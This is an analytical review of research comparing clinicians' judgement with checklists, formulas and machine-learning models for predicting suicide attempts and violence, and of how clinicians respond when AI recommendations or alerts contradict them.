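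The 2.6% in the first table does not make that a poor use of her time, because the figure applies only if the model's low rating is informative, and this hospital has almost no data on the man. A better comparison is with everyone the clinician would rate high, whatever their score. In the illustration, 4.8% of those patients attempt suicide. Even that average includes many vague worries, and a man who cannot say what he will do tomorrow has given her something more specific. A hospital that prefers to use the methods in series should therefore at least exempt patients with thin records.

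### The older compromise: a checklist and a judgement

Structured professional judgement has long combined research on groups with a clinician's view of one person, mostly in assessments of violence. *The utility of the Historical Clinical Risk -20 Scale* describes the scale, usually called the HCR-20, as one of the most studied tools of this kind.

An assessor using the HCR-20 rates 20 factors as present, partly or possibly present, or absent, based on the patient's records and an interview. Ten factors concern the past, such as earlier violence. Five concern the patient's present condition, such as his insight into his illness, and five concern his future circumstances, such as where he will live. The present and future factors may improve with treatment. The assessor then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high and says what would help to manage it.

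In the second version of the HCR-20, each factor scores 0, 1 or 2, so researchers can add up a total. The third version drops the scoring, as *The risks, needs and stages of recovery* notes, though its researchers assigned numbers to the ratings for their study. Neither version uses a formula to turn the ratings into the final judgement. An assessor can judge a man to be high risk because of one factor, such as a detailed threat against his former wife, even if most of the others are absent.

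The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), whose nine categories Hart, Michie and Cooke criticised, leaves no such freedom. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* describes how the VRAG's developers followed 618 mentally disordered violent offenders for an average of 6.8 years after their discharge from a Canadian hospital. The developers then chose and weighted the items by how well each separated those who were charged with or convicted of new violence from the rest.

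An assessor adds up the scores on 12 items to get a total between −25 and 38. The total places the offender in one of nine categories, each with its own likelihood of violent reoffending over seven and ten years (*Forecasting Stalking Recidivism Using the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM)*). Two assessors who score the items the same way must therefore reach the same total and category.

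Some of the original weights looked strange to clinicians because schizophrenia and having committed a homicide both lowered an offender's risk score. Such weights can be correct within a particular sample. If most of the other offenders were even more likely to be violent again, a man with schizophrenia would look comparatively safe. The same weights could mislead in a hospital where nearly every patient has schizophrenia. The developers removed these items when they revised the tool, according to *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*.

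The VRAG uses a formula to combine the facts, as Dawes advised. The HCR-20 makes the choice of facts more consistent, because every assessor has to consider the same 20 factors, but a person then combines them. Dawes's followers would expect this final judgement to make the prediction less accurate, while defenders of the HCR-20 would expect it to make the prediction more accurate, because an assessor can allow for an unusual fact that a formula would miss, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

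The HCR-20 has slightly higher published accuracy figures than the VRAG, but they do not prove that it predicts better. Meta-analyses put the VRAG's AUC between 0.66 and 0.73, and independent researchers have tested it more than 60 times. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* cites AUCs of 0.69 to 0.77 for the Spanish version of the HCR-20 among people with long-term psychiatric illness. The ranges overlap, and they come from different patients followed for different periods. The quality of the underlying studies is also in doubt. Secure hospitals use such tools routinely, yet Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) undertook their review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, because it was still uncertain how well the tools predict violence after discharge.

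The HCR-20 was also one of the two checklists whose items predicted violence poorly in *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*. Its total scores predicted poorly too, and the third version did worse than the second had in earlier studies. But the third version is not meant to produce a total, and the study tested individual factors and totals, not the assessors' final judgements. The result counts against the checklist as a predictor but leaves open whether those judgements would have done better.

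Researchers have not settled whether that final judgement adds accuracy. A tool's high AUC does not show that it does, since a good checklist could achieve the same AUC alone. To test this, they need to compare the assessors' ratings of low, moderate or high with the sum of the 20 factors for the same patients, and check whether the ratings still help to predict violence among patients with equal totals. Leli and Filskov's study of brain dysfunction gives some reason to doubt that the judgement adds accuracy, because clinicians who saw the rule's answer and could depart from it did worse than the rule.

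Assessors might have good reason to make a final judgement even if it adds no accuracy. Someone has to turn the 20 ratings into a plan, and a nurse cannot work out from a VRAG category whether to arrange housing or treat a man's drinking. But assessors can write a plan without labelling the patient's risk low, moderate or high. A hospital could keep writing plans while it tests the label, by recording each patient's total score and final rating and checking a year later which had predicted better.

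## Which predicts better on the same patients

In Woodford and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis, clinicians had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 85%. This gives an AUC of 0.58, because the AUC of a method that sorts patients into only two classes is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The cohort models that Spittal and colleagues pooled had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.80, but for different patients, and some groups are harder to rank than others. For example, Walsh and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.836 across a whole health system and only 0.634 among psychiatric inpatients.

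A fair comparison requires clinicians and algorithms to predict the same outcome for the same patients over the same period. Researchers in Australia and the United States have made such comparisons for suicide attempts, and the algorithms have usually predicted better.

### Three comparisons from 2014 to 2022

At Barwon Health, a regional service in Australia, clinicians had to complete an 18-item checklist at intake, every 91 days and at discharge, and rate each patient's overall suicide risk. *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks than clinician assessments* (Tran, Luo and colleagues, 2014) compares those ratings with a model built from the hospital records of 4,911 of these patients and tested on another 2,488. For the most dangerous events over periods of 30 to 180 days, the clinicians' AUC was 0.55 to 0.59 and the model's was 0.73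 to 0.79.

At a specificity of 97%, the clinicians' sensitivity for 90-day events was 8% and the model's was 28%. About 50 patients in the test group had such an event, so the clinicians identified about four of them and the model about 14. Of the three people in the test group who died by suicide within 90 days, the clinicians had rated none high risk and the model had rated two high risk.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians. Tran and colleagues excluded falls, assaults and traffic accidents, but still counted severe head injuries and very high blood alcohol as dangerous events. A model fitted to those events can learn to predict who gets hurt or drunk, whereas the clinicians were judging suicide risk. The service also used the ratings mainly as a legal record that staff had considered suicide, so some ratings may not have been careful forecasts.

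For *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report, and Electronic Health Records*, Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022) enrolled 2,000 psychiatric patients in the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and analysed the 1,818 who completed the first survey. The clinician responsible for each patient estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within one month and within six, in steps of ten percentage points. Each patient spent about 25 minutes on a tablet, answering questions about symptoms, past suicidal behaviour and life events and taking two reaction-time tests. A separate model computed a score from the patient's earlier health records. The researchers then looked for suicide attempts in health records and follow-up surveys.

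| Source of the prediction | AUC, 1 month | AUC, 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Records and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and clinician | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The records model's lead over the clinicians could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of 0.04 or 0.05. At six months, the patients' own answers predicted much better than the clinicians did. Clinicians' views improved a prediction from records, but added almost nothing once the formula included the patients' answers.

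This partly supports the defenders of clinical judgement, who stress that patients report much that coded records leave out. But the patients' reports were most useful when a formula combined them. Nock and colleagues suggest that patients may tell a computer things they would not tell a doctor, such as a history of childhood maltreatment.

The clinicians' figures came from a formula that combined each clinician's estimate with his or her confidence in it and observations about recent suicidal thoughts and attempts, so they were not purely clinical either.

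A shorter version with 20 questions and the records score did as well at one month. The 29% of patients it ranked as highest risk accounted for 65% of the attempts, and 31% of these patients attempted suicide within the month. That PPV is far higher than most in this field, mainly because the base rate was high, at 12.9%. The study took place in a single emergency department, and about 40% of patients did not complete the one-month survey. It also excluded people who were too psychotic or intoxicated to consent, for whom a clinician's direct observation might matter most.

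*Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) used far more data, from 120,398 visits to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. However, it compared a model based on patient records with screening rather than with clinical judgement. Nurses asked patients up to six set questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, while the model computed scores that staff did not see. In predicting suicide attempts within 30 days, a formula using the answers had an AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.728 for the records model. Combinations of the two had AUCs of 0.877 to 0.887. The best combination used the answers for patients who reported any suicidal thoughts or behaviour and the records score for those who reported none.

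The records model's usefulness depends on how many patients a hospital can follow up. The 5% of visits ranked highest by the answers alone included 73% of the visits followed by an attempt, compared with 70% to 76% for the combinations and 17% for the records model. The model was therefore little help with the most obvious cases, but it helped by ranking the many patients who had answered no.

All three studies covered only or mostly adults. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk in the Emergency Department* (2025) notes that little research has compared screening with algorithms in children and adolescents.

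### The same facts, weighed by clinicians and by a formula

In 2025 Bentley, Kennedy and colleagues published a much larger test of clinicians' own ratings in *JAMA Psychiatry*. Between July 2019 and February 2023, 2,577 clinicians assessed 89,957 patients aged five and over at 12 Mass General Brigham hospitals. Nonacs (2025) summarises the results in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk*.

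The clinicians followed a protocol called SAFE-T. They recorded risk factors and protective factors, asked about suicidal thoughts, plans, behaviour and intent, and rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. SAFE-T has no formula for the rating. *Digitalized suicide risk assessment in emergency psychiatry services* describes it as a way to organise information, and says that assessments therefore vary between clinicians and are hard to compare.

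Bentley and colleagues counted emergency visits that staff had coded as suicide attempts. They trained machine-learning models on 87 items the clinicians had recorded during the same assessments.

| Setting | Attempts within 90 days | Clinicians' AUC (95% interval) | Best models' AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 (0.72–0.81) | 0.87 (0.83–0.90) |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 (0.59–0.69) | 0.79 (0.74–0.84) |
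| Emergency | 2.40% | 0.60 (0.55–0.64) | 0.76 (0.72–0.80) |

The intervals do not overlap in any setting, and the results were similar over 180 days.

The origin of the 87 items matters more than the size of the gap, because the clinicians had collected every fact the models used. They also had the patient's manner and anything else that did not fit on the form. In most comparisons the model has years of coded history that a clinician has no time to read, so it may predict better because it has more information. Here the clinicians' evidence was good, but they lost some of its value when they combined it into one rating. The result fits Dawes's view that people are better at gathering facts than at combining them.

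Tran and colleagues had found the same thing on a smaller scale. A formula they fitted to the 18 checklist ratings and some demographic data predicted significantly better than the overall rating from the clinicians who had filled in the checklist.

Clinicians may go wrong by giving reassuring facts too much weight. Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, examined 269,374 standard evaluations of 153,736 VHA patients. Suicidal thoughts, access to firearms and preparations for an attempt were associated with suicide within 30 days and within a year. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found no such association for any protective factor on the form, including hope and social support. A clinician who lets a supportive family cancel out recent preparations would therefore make a mistake that using a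 fitted formula would tend to prevent. The psychiatrist in Case A may be making a milder version of this mistake when she takes reassurance from the woman's summer plans.

The formula still depends on clinicians to ask the questions and record the answers carefully. If they rushed through the 87 items because a computer would produce the rating, the formula's accuracy would probably fall.

AUCs do not show how many patients a better ranking would help. As a rough illustration, suppose that risk estimates follow bell curves of equal width among patients who will and will not attempt suicide, and that each method is set to a specificity of 95%. Among 10,000 emergency patients, 240 of whom will attempt suicide, a method with an AUC of 0.60 would identify about 24 of them and one with an AUC of 0.76 about 62, each with 488 false alarms. Among 100,000 outpatients, 120 of whom will attempt suicide,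 clinicians would identify about 33 and the models about 58, each with nearly 5,000 false alarms. The models would be clearly better in both settings, but their PPV would be only 11% in the emergency department and 1.1% in the clinics.

The clinicians did better with outpatients, for whom their AUC was as high as the models' in the emergency department. Outpatients range from people who are nearly well to people in serious danger, which makes them easier to rank than emergency patients, most of whom are in some kind of trouble. Outpatient clinicians may also know their patients better. The man in Case B met his clinician in the setting where clinical ratings did worst, but that doesn't make his low score more reliable, because his record is so thin. A formula that used his answers from that night would suit him better.

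### Why clinicians may be better than they look

Clinicians act on their own warnings. If a psychiatrist correctly judges that a man is about to attempt suicide, and treatment prevents the attempt, the researchers will count her warning as a false alarm.

Suppose clinicians rate 100 of 1,000 emergency patients as high risk. Without treatment, 30 of those 100 would attempt suicide, as would 45 of the other 900, and the clinicians' AUC would be 0.66. If staff treat only the 100 and prevent 15 of the 30 attempts, the AUC falls to 0.58, although the clinicians' judgement is no worse.

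Clinicians may be predicting a different outcome from the one used to score them. Nock and colleagues asked clinicians for the chance of a suicide attempt "if untreated", then compared the answers with what happened to patients who could have had treatment. A model fitted to past records is less affected by this mismatch, because it learns what happened to patients after whatever treatment they received.

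Hospital admission probably causes the largest distortion. Bentley and colleagues measured attempts by emergency visits, which patients are unlikely to make while already on a ward. The patients whom clinicians thought least safe at home may therefore have had less time in which an attempt could be recorded.

Treatment is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. If it prevented only one in ten attempts in the example above, the AUC would fall from 0.66 to 0.65. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study also did worse than the models with outpatients, whom staff would seldom have admitted straight away. At Vanderbilt, the distortion should have made screening look less accurate, because positive answers triggered advice to staff while the model's scores stayed hidden. The answers still predicted attempts better than the model did.

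Clinicians also lose accuracy when they have to express an estimate as one of a few levels. Two patients with the same rating count as a tie, even if the clinician was more worried about one of them. How much accuracy she loses depends on how she uses the scale. Suppose her private estimates have an AUC of 0.76. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the AUC falls only to 0.74 if she spreads patients sensibly over four levels, with about half in the lowest and 5% in the highest. It falls to 0.60 if she rates the top 5% high and everyone else the same.

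Clinicians sometimes use scales unevenly. *Predicting Risk of Suicide Attempt Using History of Physical Illnesses From Electronic Medical Records* used the same kind of 18-item checklist as Tran and colleagues, and clinicians gave the lowest of five overall ratings in only 8% of 16,858 assessments.

Vanderbilt sorted patients into colour-coded groups according to their screening answers. Separating the highest group from everyone else gave an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.824 for the formula that used the individual answers, though the formula also weighted them. Coarse ratings are therefore a serious rival explanation for some of the gap Bentley and colleagues found. They cannot be the only problem, because Nock and colleagues' clinicians had 11 levels to choose from and still predicted poorly. Different clinicians also rate similar patients differently, and *Suicide risk assessment* describes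 the reliability of such assessments as moderate at best.

Hospital records also miss attempts. Someone who takes an overdose and sleeps it off at home may never see a doctor, and someone who goes to a hospital outside the system will not appear in its data. Bentley and colleagues recorded attempts within 90 days for 2.4% of emergency patients. Nock and colleagues, who also asked patients about attempts, estimated 12.9% within one month at a hospital in the same system. Their participants were in psychiatric distress and had agreed to take part, so the groups were not equivalent, but recruitment probably does not explain all of the fivefold difference.

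When a hospital has no record of an attempt, a correct warning is counted as a false alarm, whether it came from a clinician or a model. Missing attempts can also bias the comparison in the model's favour. If the records mainly capture people who return to the same emergency department, a model can score well by predicting who will return. In Tran and colleagues' model, the strongest predictor of moderately dangerous events was an emergency department visit in the previous three months.

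A better comparison would ask clinicians for a percentage instead of a risk level, record what treatment each patient received, and ask patients afterwards about suicide attempts. Until someone runs one, Bentley and colleagues' results are good evidence that a formula ranks patients better than the ratings clinicians now record, but weaker evidence that it would do better than the best judgement clinicians could make.

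### Daily surveys and language models

A new study by Nock's team at Harvard collects patients' own accounts much more often. *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026), from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, describes the work ahead of its publication in a psychology journal in October 2026. The researchers followed more than 600 people who had recently received emergency psychiatric care or, for those aged 12 to 19, inpatient treatment for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A phone app offered them six short surveys a day for three months, then one a day for the next three months.

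Each survey had 20 questions answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Three were about suicidal urges, intent and the ability to resist, and the rest were about moods. Using the answers and the time people took to open and finish a survey, the team predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened. Agitation was a much stronger sign than depression, and each extra point of agitation raised the likelihood of an attempt by 11%.

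The 75% is a sensitivity, and Harvard FAS gives no false-alarm rate. That rate matters a great deal over a period as short as a week. If an attempt occurred in one of every 200 weeks of follow-up and the system raised no alarm in 90% of the other weeks, only 3.6% of its alarms would be correct. If it raised no alarm in 99% of them, 27% would be correct. Harvard FAS also reports no predictions by clinicians for the same people, so the result does not show that the surveys predict better than a clinician who phoned every week.

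The team's other figure, 87%, covers "suicide-related events", which include hospital admissions to prevent an attempt. Counting these admissions partly solves the problem that treatment can make a correct warning look wrong. But the app also alerted staff when someone reported high suicidal intent. If an alert led to an admission, the same answer may have helped both to predict the event and to cause it.

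Studies of language models have mostly compared their ratings with experts' ratings, not with what later happened to patients. In early comparisons, chatbots' ratings of suicide risk agreed with experts' more closely when the risk was very low or very high than when it was in between. Agreement with experts doesn't show that the ratings are accurate. A chatbot that gave exactly the same ratings as the emergency department clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study would have had the same AUC, 0.60. To find out whether a language model predicts better than a clinician, researchers would have to give both the same interview or notes and then follow the patients.

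### Accuracy by sex and ethnic group

An average may not show large differences between groups. Walsh and colleagues reported that staff would need to screen 256 men or 323 women to find one patient who went on to attempt suicide. The number was 373 for White patients, 176 for Black patients and 407 for patients of other ethnic groups.

These numbers depend on the base rate, as PPV does, so they don't directly measure how well the model works for each group. In Wilimitis and colleagues' data, from the same medical centre, an attempt followed within 30 days of 0.23% of men's visits and 0.12% of women's. That difference alone would make the number for men about half the number for women. The actual gap was smaller, which suggests that the model may have been slightly better at telling higher-risk from lower-risk patients among women than among men.

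The base rate does not explain the figures for Black and White patients. In Wilimitis and colleagues' data, attempts followed 0.20% of Black patients' visits and 0.17% of White patients', a difference far too small to halve the number needed to screen. The model may have ranked Black patients more accurately at that medical centre, or chance may explain part of the result, because Wilimitis and colleagues recorded only 44 attempts after Black patients' visits. A low number needed to screen also does not necessarily mean that a model works well for a group. A model that flagged only the most obvious cases would have a low number and still miss most of the people who needed help.

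There is even less evidence on whether clinicians predict equally well for all groups of patients. Nonacs gives no figures by sex or ethnic group for clinicians or models. About 5% of the patients in Bentley and colleagues' study, roughly 4,800, were Black. If all of them had been outpatients, only about six would have attempted suicide within 90 days at the average rate. Nock and colleagues' sample included 142 Black patients. At that sample's average rate, about 18 of them would have attempted suicide within a month, and only five or six of those would have been in the part of the sample used for testing.

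These samples are too small to test Mullainathan's claim that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. A large health system can at least calculate an algorithm's sensitivity for Black women, for example, from its records. To do the same for its clinicians, it would first need them to record their predictions in a consistent form.

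## What clinicians do with a score that contradicts them, and what happens to patients

A formula that ranks patients better than clinicians do won't help patients if clinicians ignore it, and it may harm them if clinicians follow it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking. Distrust is the opposite failure, in which a clinician rejects advice that would have corrected a mistake.

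To judge the effect of a program's advice, researchers have to know who was right as well as how often clinicians changed their minds. In a study of ear disease, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images, saw a program's diagnosis and could then change their own. They corrected 384 errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones, so helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by about eight to one. The program had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer in 33 of those 46 cases, so wrong advice can explain at most 13. When clinicians rejected a diagnosis that differed from their own, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time.

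Psychiatric decisions seldom have an agreed correct answer. Researchers therefore compare clinicians' choices with expert opinion, or record only whether doctors changed their minds.

### Early experiments with antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, used expert opinion. In August 2019 they asked 220 US clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants in 17 cases based on five invented patients. Five cases came without advice, and the other 12 came with a recommendation that the researchers had written but attributed to a machine-learning model. Eight recommendations were good and four were bad.

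Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had already rated each drug for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice. A clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose.

| Advice shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Correct and wrong together | 0.356 |
| Copying the advice every time | 0.667 |

Clinicians were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. They were more accurate with correct advice, but that improvement could have been due to chance. With two correct recommendations for every wrong one, the gain and the loss cancelled out.

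Automation bias explains the loss, but distrust lowered scores more. If the clinicians had copied every recommendation, including the bad ones, they would have scored almost twice as high. Even with the best drug named on the screen, they scored only 0.384 out of 1. A follower of Meehl could take this as another case of experts overriding a better rule. The clinicians had some excuse, though, because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so nobody could learn how far to trust the advice.

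Wrong advice misled clinicians but barely changed their confidence, which they rated at 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. Clinicians who said they knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who called themselves extremely familiar with it did so 5% of the time. But accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose, so this scepticism did not improve their choices.

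*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) tested distrust more directly. The researchers recruited 83 psychiatrists and trainees, most of them from one Canadian hospital, and showed them notes from four visits by a fictional woman with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation, some correct and some not. Everyone saw the same material, but the researchers told about half the participants that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and told the rest that another psychiatrist had.

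The researchers had expected the AI label to raise ratings, but it lowered them. Participants liked the summaries less when they thought AI had written them, whether or not the summaries were correct. For treatment recommendations, the label lowered ratings only when the advice was correct, so it did not make participants more critical of bad advice. The preference for human work was smaller when participants judged a summary's accuracy or completeness, perhaps because this made them compare it with the full note. Participants rated the advice but did not choose a treatment, so the experiment does not show whether the label would have changed a prescription.

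### Where the "two-thirds" figure comes from

In the Psychiatric Times debate on compulsory AI in emergency departments, opponents of a mandate say that primary-care physicians changed their recommendations to match an AI in nearly two-thirds of the cases where it contradicted them, "sometimes inappropriately". The figure matches a result in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), but that result is much narrower than the claim.

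Ryan's team surveyed 420 US family doctors and general internists online in 2023. Each doctor read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and said whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or for an ADHD assessment. The doctors then read about an invented AI tool, saw its recommendation and made a final decision. The published results are percentages, but readers can work out the number of doctors in each group from these, the confidence intervals and the total.

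| Doctor's first view | AI's recommendation | Doctors who changed their decision |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat or refer | Treat or refer | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Do not treat or refer | Do not treat or refer | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| Treat or refer | Do not treat or refer | 39 of 181 (22%) |
| Treat or refer | Treat or refer | 8 of 176 (5%) |

The two-thirds figure describes 20 of 30 doctors, all of whom had first decided against treatment. Across both kinds of conflict, 59 of 211 doctors (28%) changed their decision. Some might have done so anyway, because 18% of the doctors who opposed treatment moved towards it even when the AI agreed with them. The answer format may also have contributed, since the first question used a five-point scale and the last required a yes or no.

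The word "inappropriately" is also unsupported. The experiment had no correct answer, so a doctor who changed her mind may have corrected a mistake or made one.

The doctors were much more willing to start treatment on the AI's advice than to withhold it. Ryan and colleagues suggest that refusing a recommended treatment may feel legally riskier. The doctors may also have been responding to the tool's stated certainty, which was higher when it recommended treatment than when it recommended against it.

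The result is mildly reassuring for the man in Case B, because most doctors who wanted to act did so against the AI's recommendation. But about one in five followed the recommendation instead, and the decisions were only about prescriptions or referrals. Sending a possibly suicidal man home at night is a far more serious decision, and clinicians might respond differently to a low score.

The doctors also seemed to underestimate the AI's influence. In the group where 20 of 30 changed their decision, only eight said they would have decided differently without the AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, doctors told interviewers they expected to keep the final say and that AI advice would need a physician's "stamp of approval". They may do so without noticing how much the advice has influenced their decisions.

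Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, found the opposite error. In 2022, 22 doctors chose antidepressants for three invented patients, before and after seeing simulated chances of recovery and of three side effects. The software showed these figures in one of three ways:

- **Probabilities alone.** Doctors changed 26% of their choices.
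- **A ranking that used experts' weights.** The software combined the figures according to how much three senior psychiatrists thought each outcome mattered. Doctors changed 16% of their choices.
- **A ranking that used the doctor's own weights.** Doctors moved sliders to say how much each outcome mattered for the patient. They changed 33% of their choices.

These percentages correspond to five of 19, three of 19 and six of 18 choices, so only three decisions separate the highest rate from the lowest. The doctors said they had changed their minds more often than they had. With the sliders, 59% reported a change, but the software recorded 33%. Researchers measuring AI's influence on clinicians should therefore record decisions before and after, as both of these teams did, rather than rely on what clinicians say.

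Neither experiment can show which changes were helpful and which were harmful. A debate in Psychiatric Times cites a 2026 review for a clear case of harm, in which up to 30% of physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong AI suggestion under time pressure. "Up to" implies that 30% was the worst result, not the typical one, and it is unclear from the debate whether the diagnoses were psychiatric.

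Language models may affect treatment without giving a score. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared notes from annual check-ups in a large Massachusetts hospital system. Some clinicians had used AI scribes, which draft a note from the conversation with the patient. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment*, the AI-written notes mentioned more symptoms on average, but clinicians who used scribes were less likely to diagnose or address depression. The researchers compared past visits instead of assigning scribes at random, so other differences between the clinicians may explain the result.

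### Whether explanations help

Brown, Benhamou and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention*, surveyed 68 US mental-health clinicians about software that flags patients for suicide risk. Nearly all (94%) wanted to see the facts behind a flag, and 88% said those facts would influence treatment. The share who said they would change what they did was 94% for an increase in suicidal thoughts, 31% for a heart condition and 25% for middle age.

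This preference works against one of the strengths of statistical prediction, which is that a model can use facts that seem to have little to do with suicide. Clinicians are least willing to act on those facts. If the software lists heart disease as a reason, a clinician may dismiss a correct warning because the reason seems irrelevant. Brown and colleagues also worry that clinicians will mistake the listed facts for causes and change the treatment plan to target them.

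Jacobs and colleagues tested whether explaining a recommendation improves decisions. Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had an empty one that only mentioned the patient's diagnostic codes. Others listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The rest gave a prescribing rule, for example that a sedating drug suits a patient who cannot sleep.

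None of the explanations made clinicians more accurate when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the list of four facts seemed to reduce accuracy, which was 0.262 compared with 0.357 without any advice. This was the only version whose fall was statistically significant on its own. With the prescribing rules, accuracy was 0.327. The fall might have been smaller because clinicians can check a rule against what they know about the drug, but the differences between the explanations could be chance.

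A list of facts about the patient may be persuasive because the facts are true. The list makes a recommendation look tailored to her without showing that the drug suits her. In Case A, the software might list the overdose and the emergency visits, which the psychiatrist already knows about.

Ryan's team varied how much they told doctors about the AI tool, and the longer description made no difference to the doctors' decisions. However, the description covered the tool in general and did not explain its recommendation for the particular patient.

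Doctors in Kleinerman and colleagues' study rated the sliders 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.3 for the bare probabilities. One participant complained that the experts' ranking weighed the outcomes for them, which is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". The sliders fit the division of labour implied by McCradden and colleagues' argument, in which software estimates probabilities and the clinician and patient decide what matters. But the doctors rated only how useful the tool felt, and nobody measured whether it helped them choose better drugs.

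### Pop-ups and passive warnings at Vanderbilt

Clinicians may behave differently when a real patient is waiting. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested alerts during ordinary appointments at Vanderbilt's neurology clinics. Not all of these clinics routinely asked about suicide, though some neurological diseases, such as Huntington's, raise the risk of it.

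When a patient checked in, a model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. An estimate of 2% or more triggered an alert, which happened at 596 of 7,732 appointments over six months. These appointments involved 561 patients and 71 clinicians. The software randomly showed either a pop-up window that interrupted the clinician's work or a line in the patient's summary panel that read "elevated suicide risk score". In either case the clinician could decide whether to assess the patient's risk in person.

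| | Pop-up | Passive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician did not choose to assess | 168 (58%) | 295 (96%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up was far more effective than the passive alert, which may have been no better than no alert. A year earlier, when these clinics had no alerts, clinicians documented an assessment at 8% of appointments for patients with similar predicted risk.

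The 58% and 96% do not measure how often clinicians disagreed with the model. Clinicians had to move the cursor over an icon to see the details of the passive alert, and many may never have noticed the icon. They left comments at only 40 appointments, and called the alert inappropriate for the patient in only four comments. The 42% may overstate how many patients were assessed, because the notes contain no record of almost half of the clinicians' decisions to assess after a pop-up.

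The trial cannot show whether alerts prevent suicide attempts. Both groups received alerts, and Walsh and colleagues found no record of an attempt, an episode of suicidal thoughts or a psychiatric admission within 30 days in either group. If 1% of flagged patients would attempt suicide within 30 days without alerts, and alerts prevented one attempt in five, a trial comparing alerts with no alerts would need about 36,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

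The model's average risk estimate for these patients was about 3.4%, which implies about 20 suicide attempts after 596 appointments. Staff recorded none, and chance can't explain so large a difference. The assessments can't explain it either, because most patients weren't assessed. The model may have greatly overestimated risk in neurology patients, or patients may have attempted suicide without it appearing in Vanderbilt's records, for instance because they went to another hospital. Overestimation is plausible because Walsh's team had already found that the model performed better in some settings than in others. As far as the records show, clinicians who ignored these alerts did no harm in the following month.

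### How many alerts clinicians can answer

Clinicians who receive too many warnings may start to dismiss them unread, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In the Psychiatric Times debate, opponents of compulsory scores say that clinicians report alarm fatigue within 30 days where scoring is mandatory, and that dismissing a warning may expose a clinician to legal risk. But too many suicide alerts can hardly explain the result at Vanderbilt, where 71 clinicians received 289 pop-ups in six months, about four each. The clinicians may have been tired of the record system's other alerts, or short of time.

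A large mental-health service would produce many more alerts. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (2020), Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues took the suicide-attempt version of the model HealthPartners uses and ran it on a year of past data from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, covering 1.4 million mental-health visits by 254,779 patients. No clinician saw an alert, so the study can estimate how many there would have been but can't show how anyone would have responded.

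| Threshold for an alert | Median number of flagged visits a day |
|---|---|
| Top 5% of scores | 162 |
| Top 1% | 14 |
| Top 0.5% | 4 |

At the lowest threshold, the positive predictive value was 6.4%, so about ten of each day's 162 flagged visits would have preceded an attempt within 90 days. If staff spent half an hour on each flagged visit, the work would take 81 hours a day across the region. The highest threshold would reduce that to two hours. But even the lowest threshold missed 59% of the attempts, and a higher one must miss at least as many.

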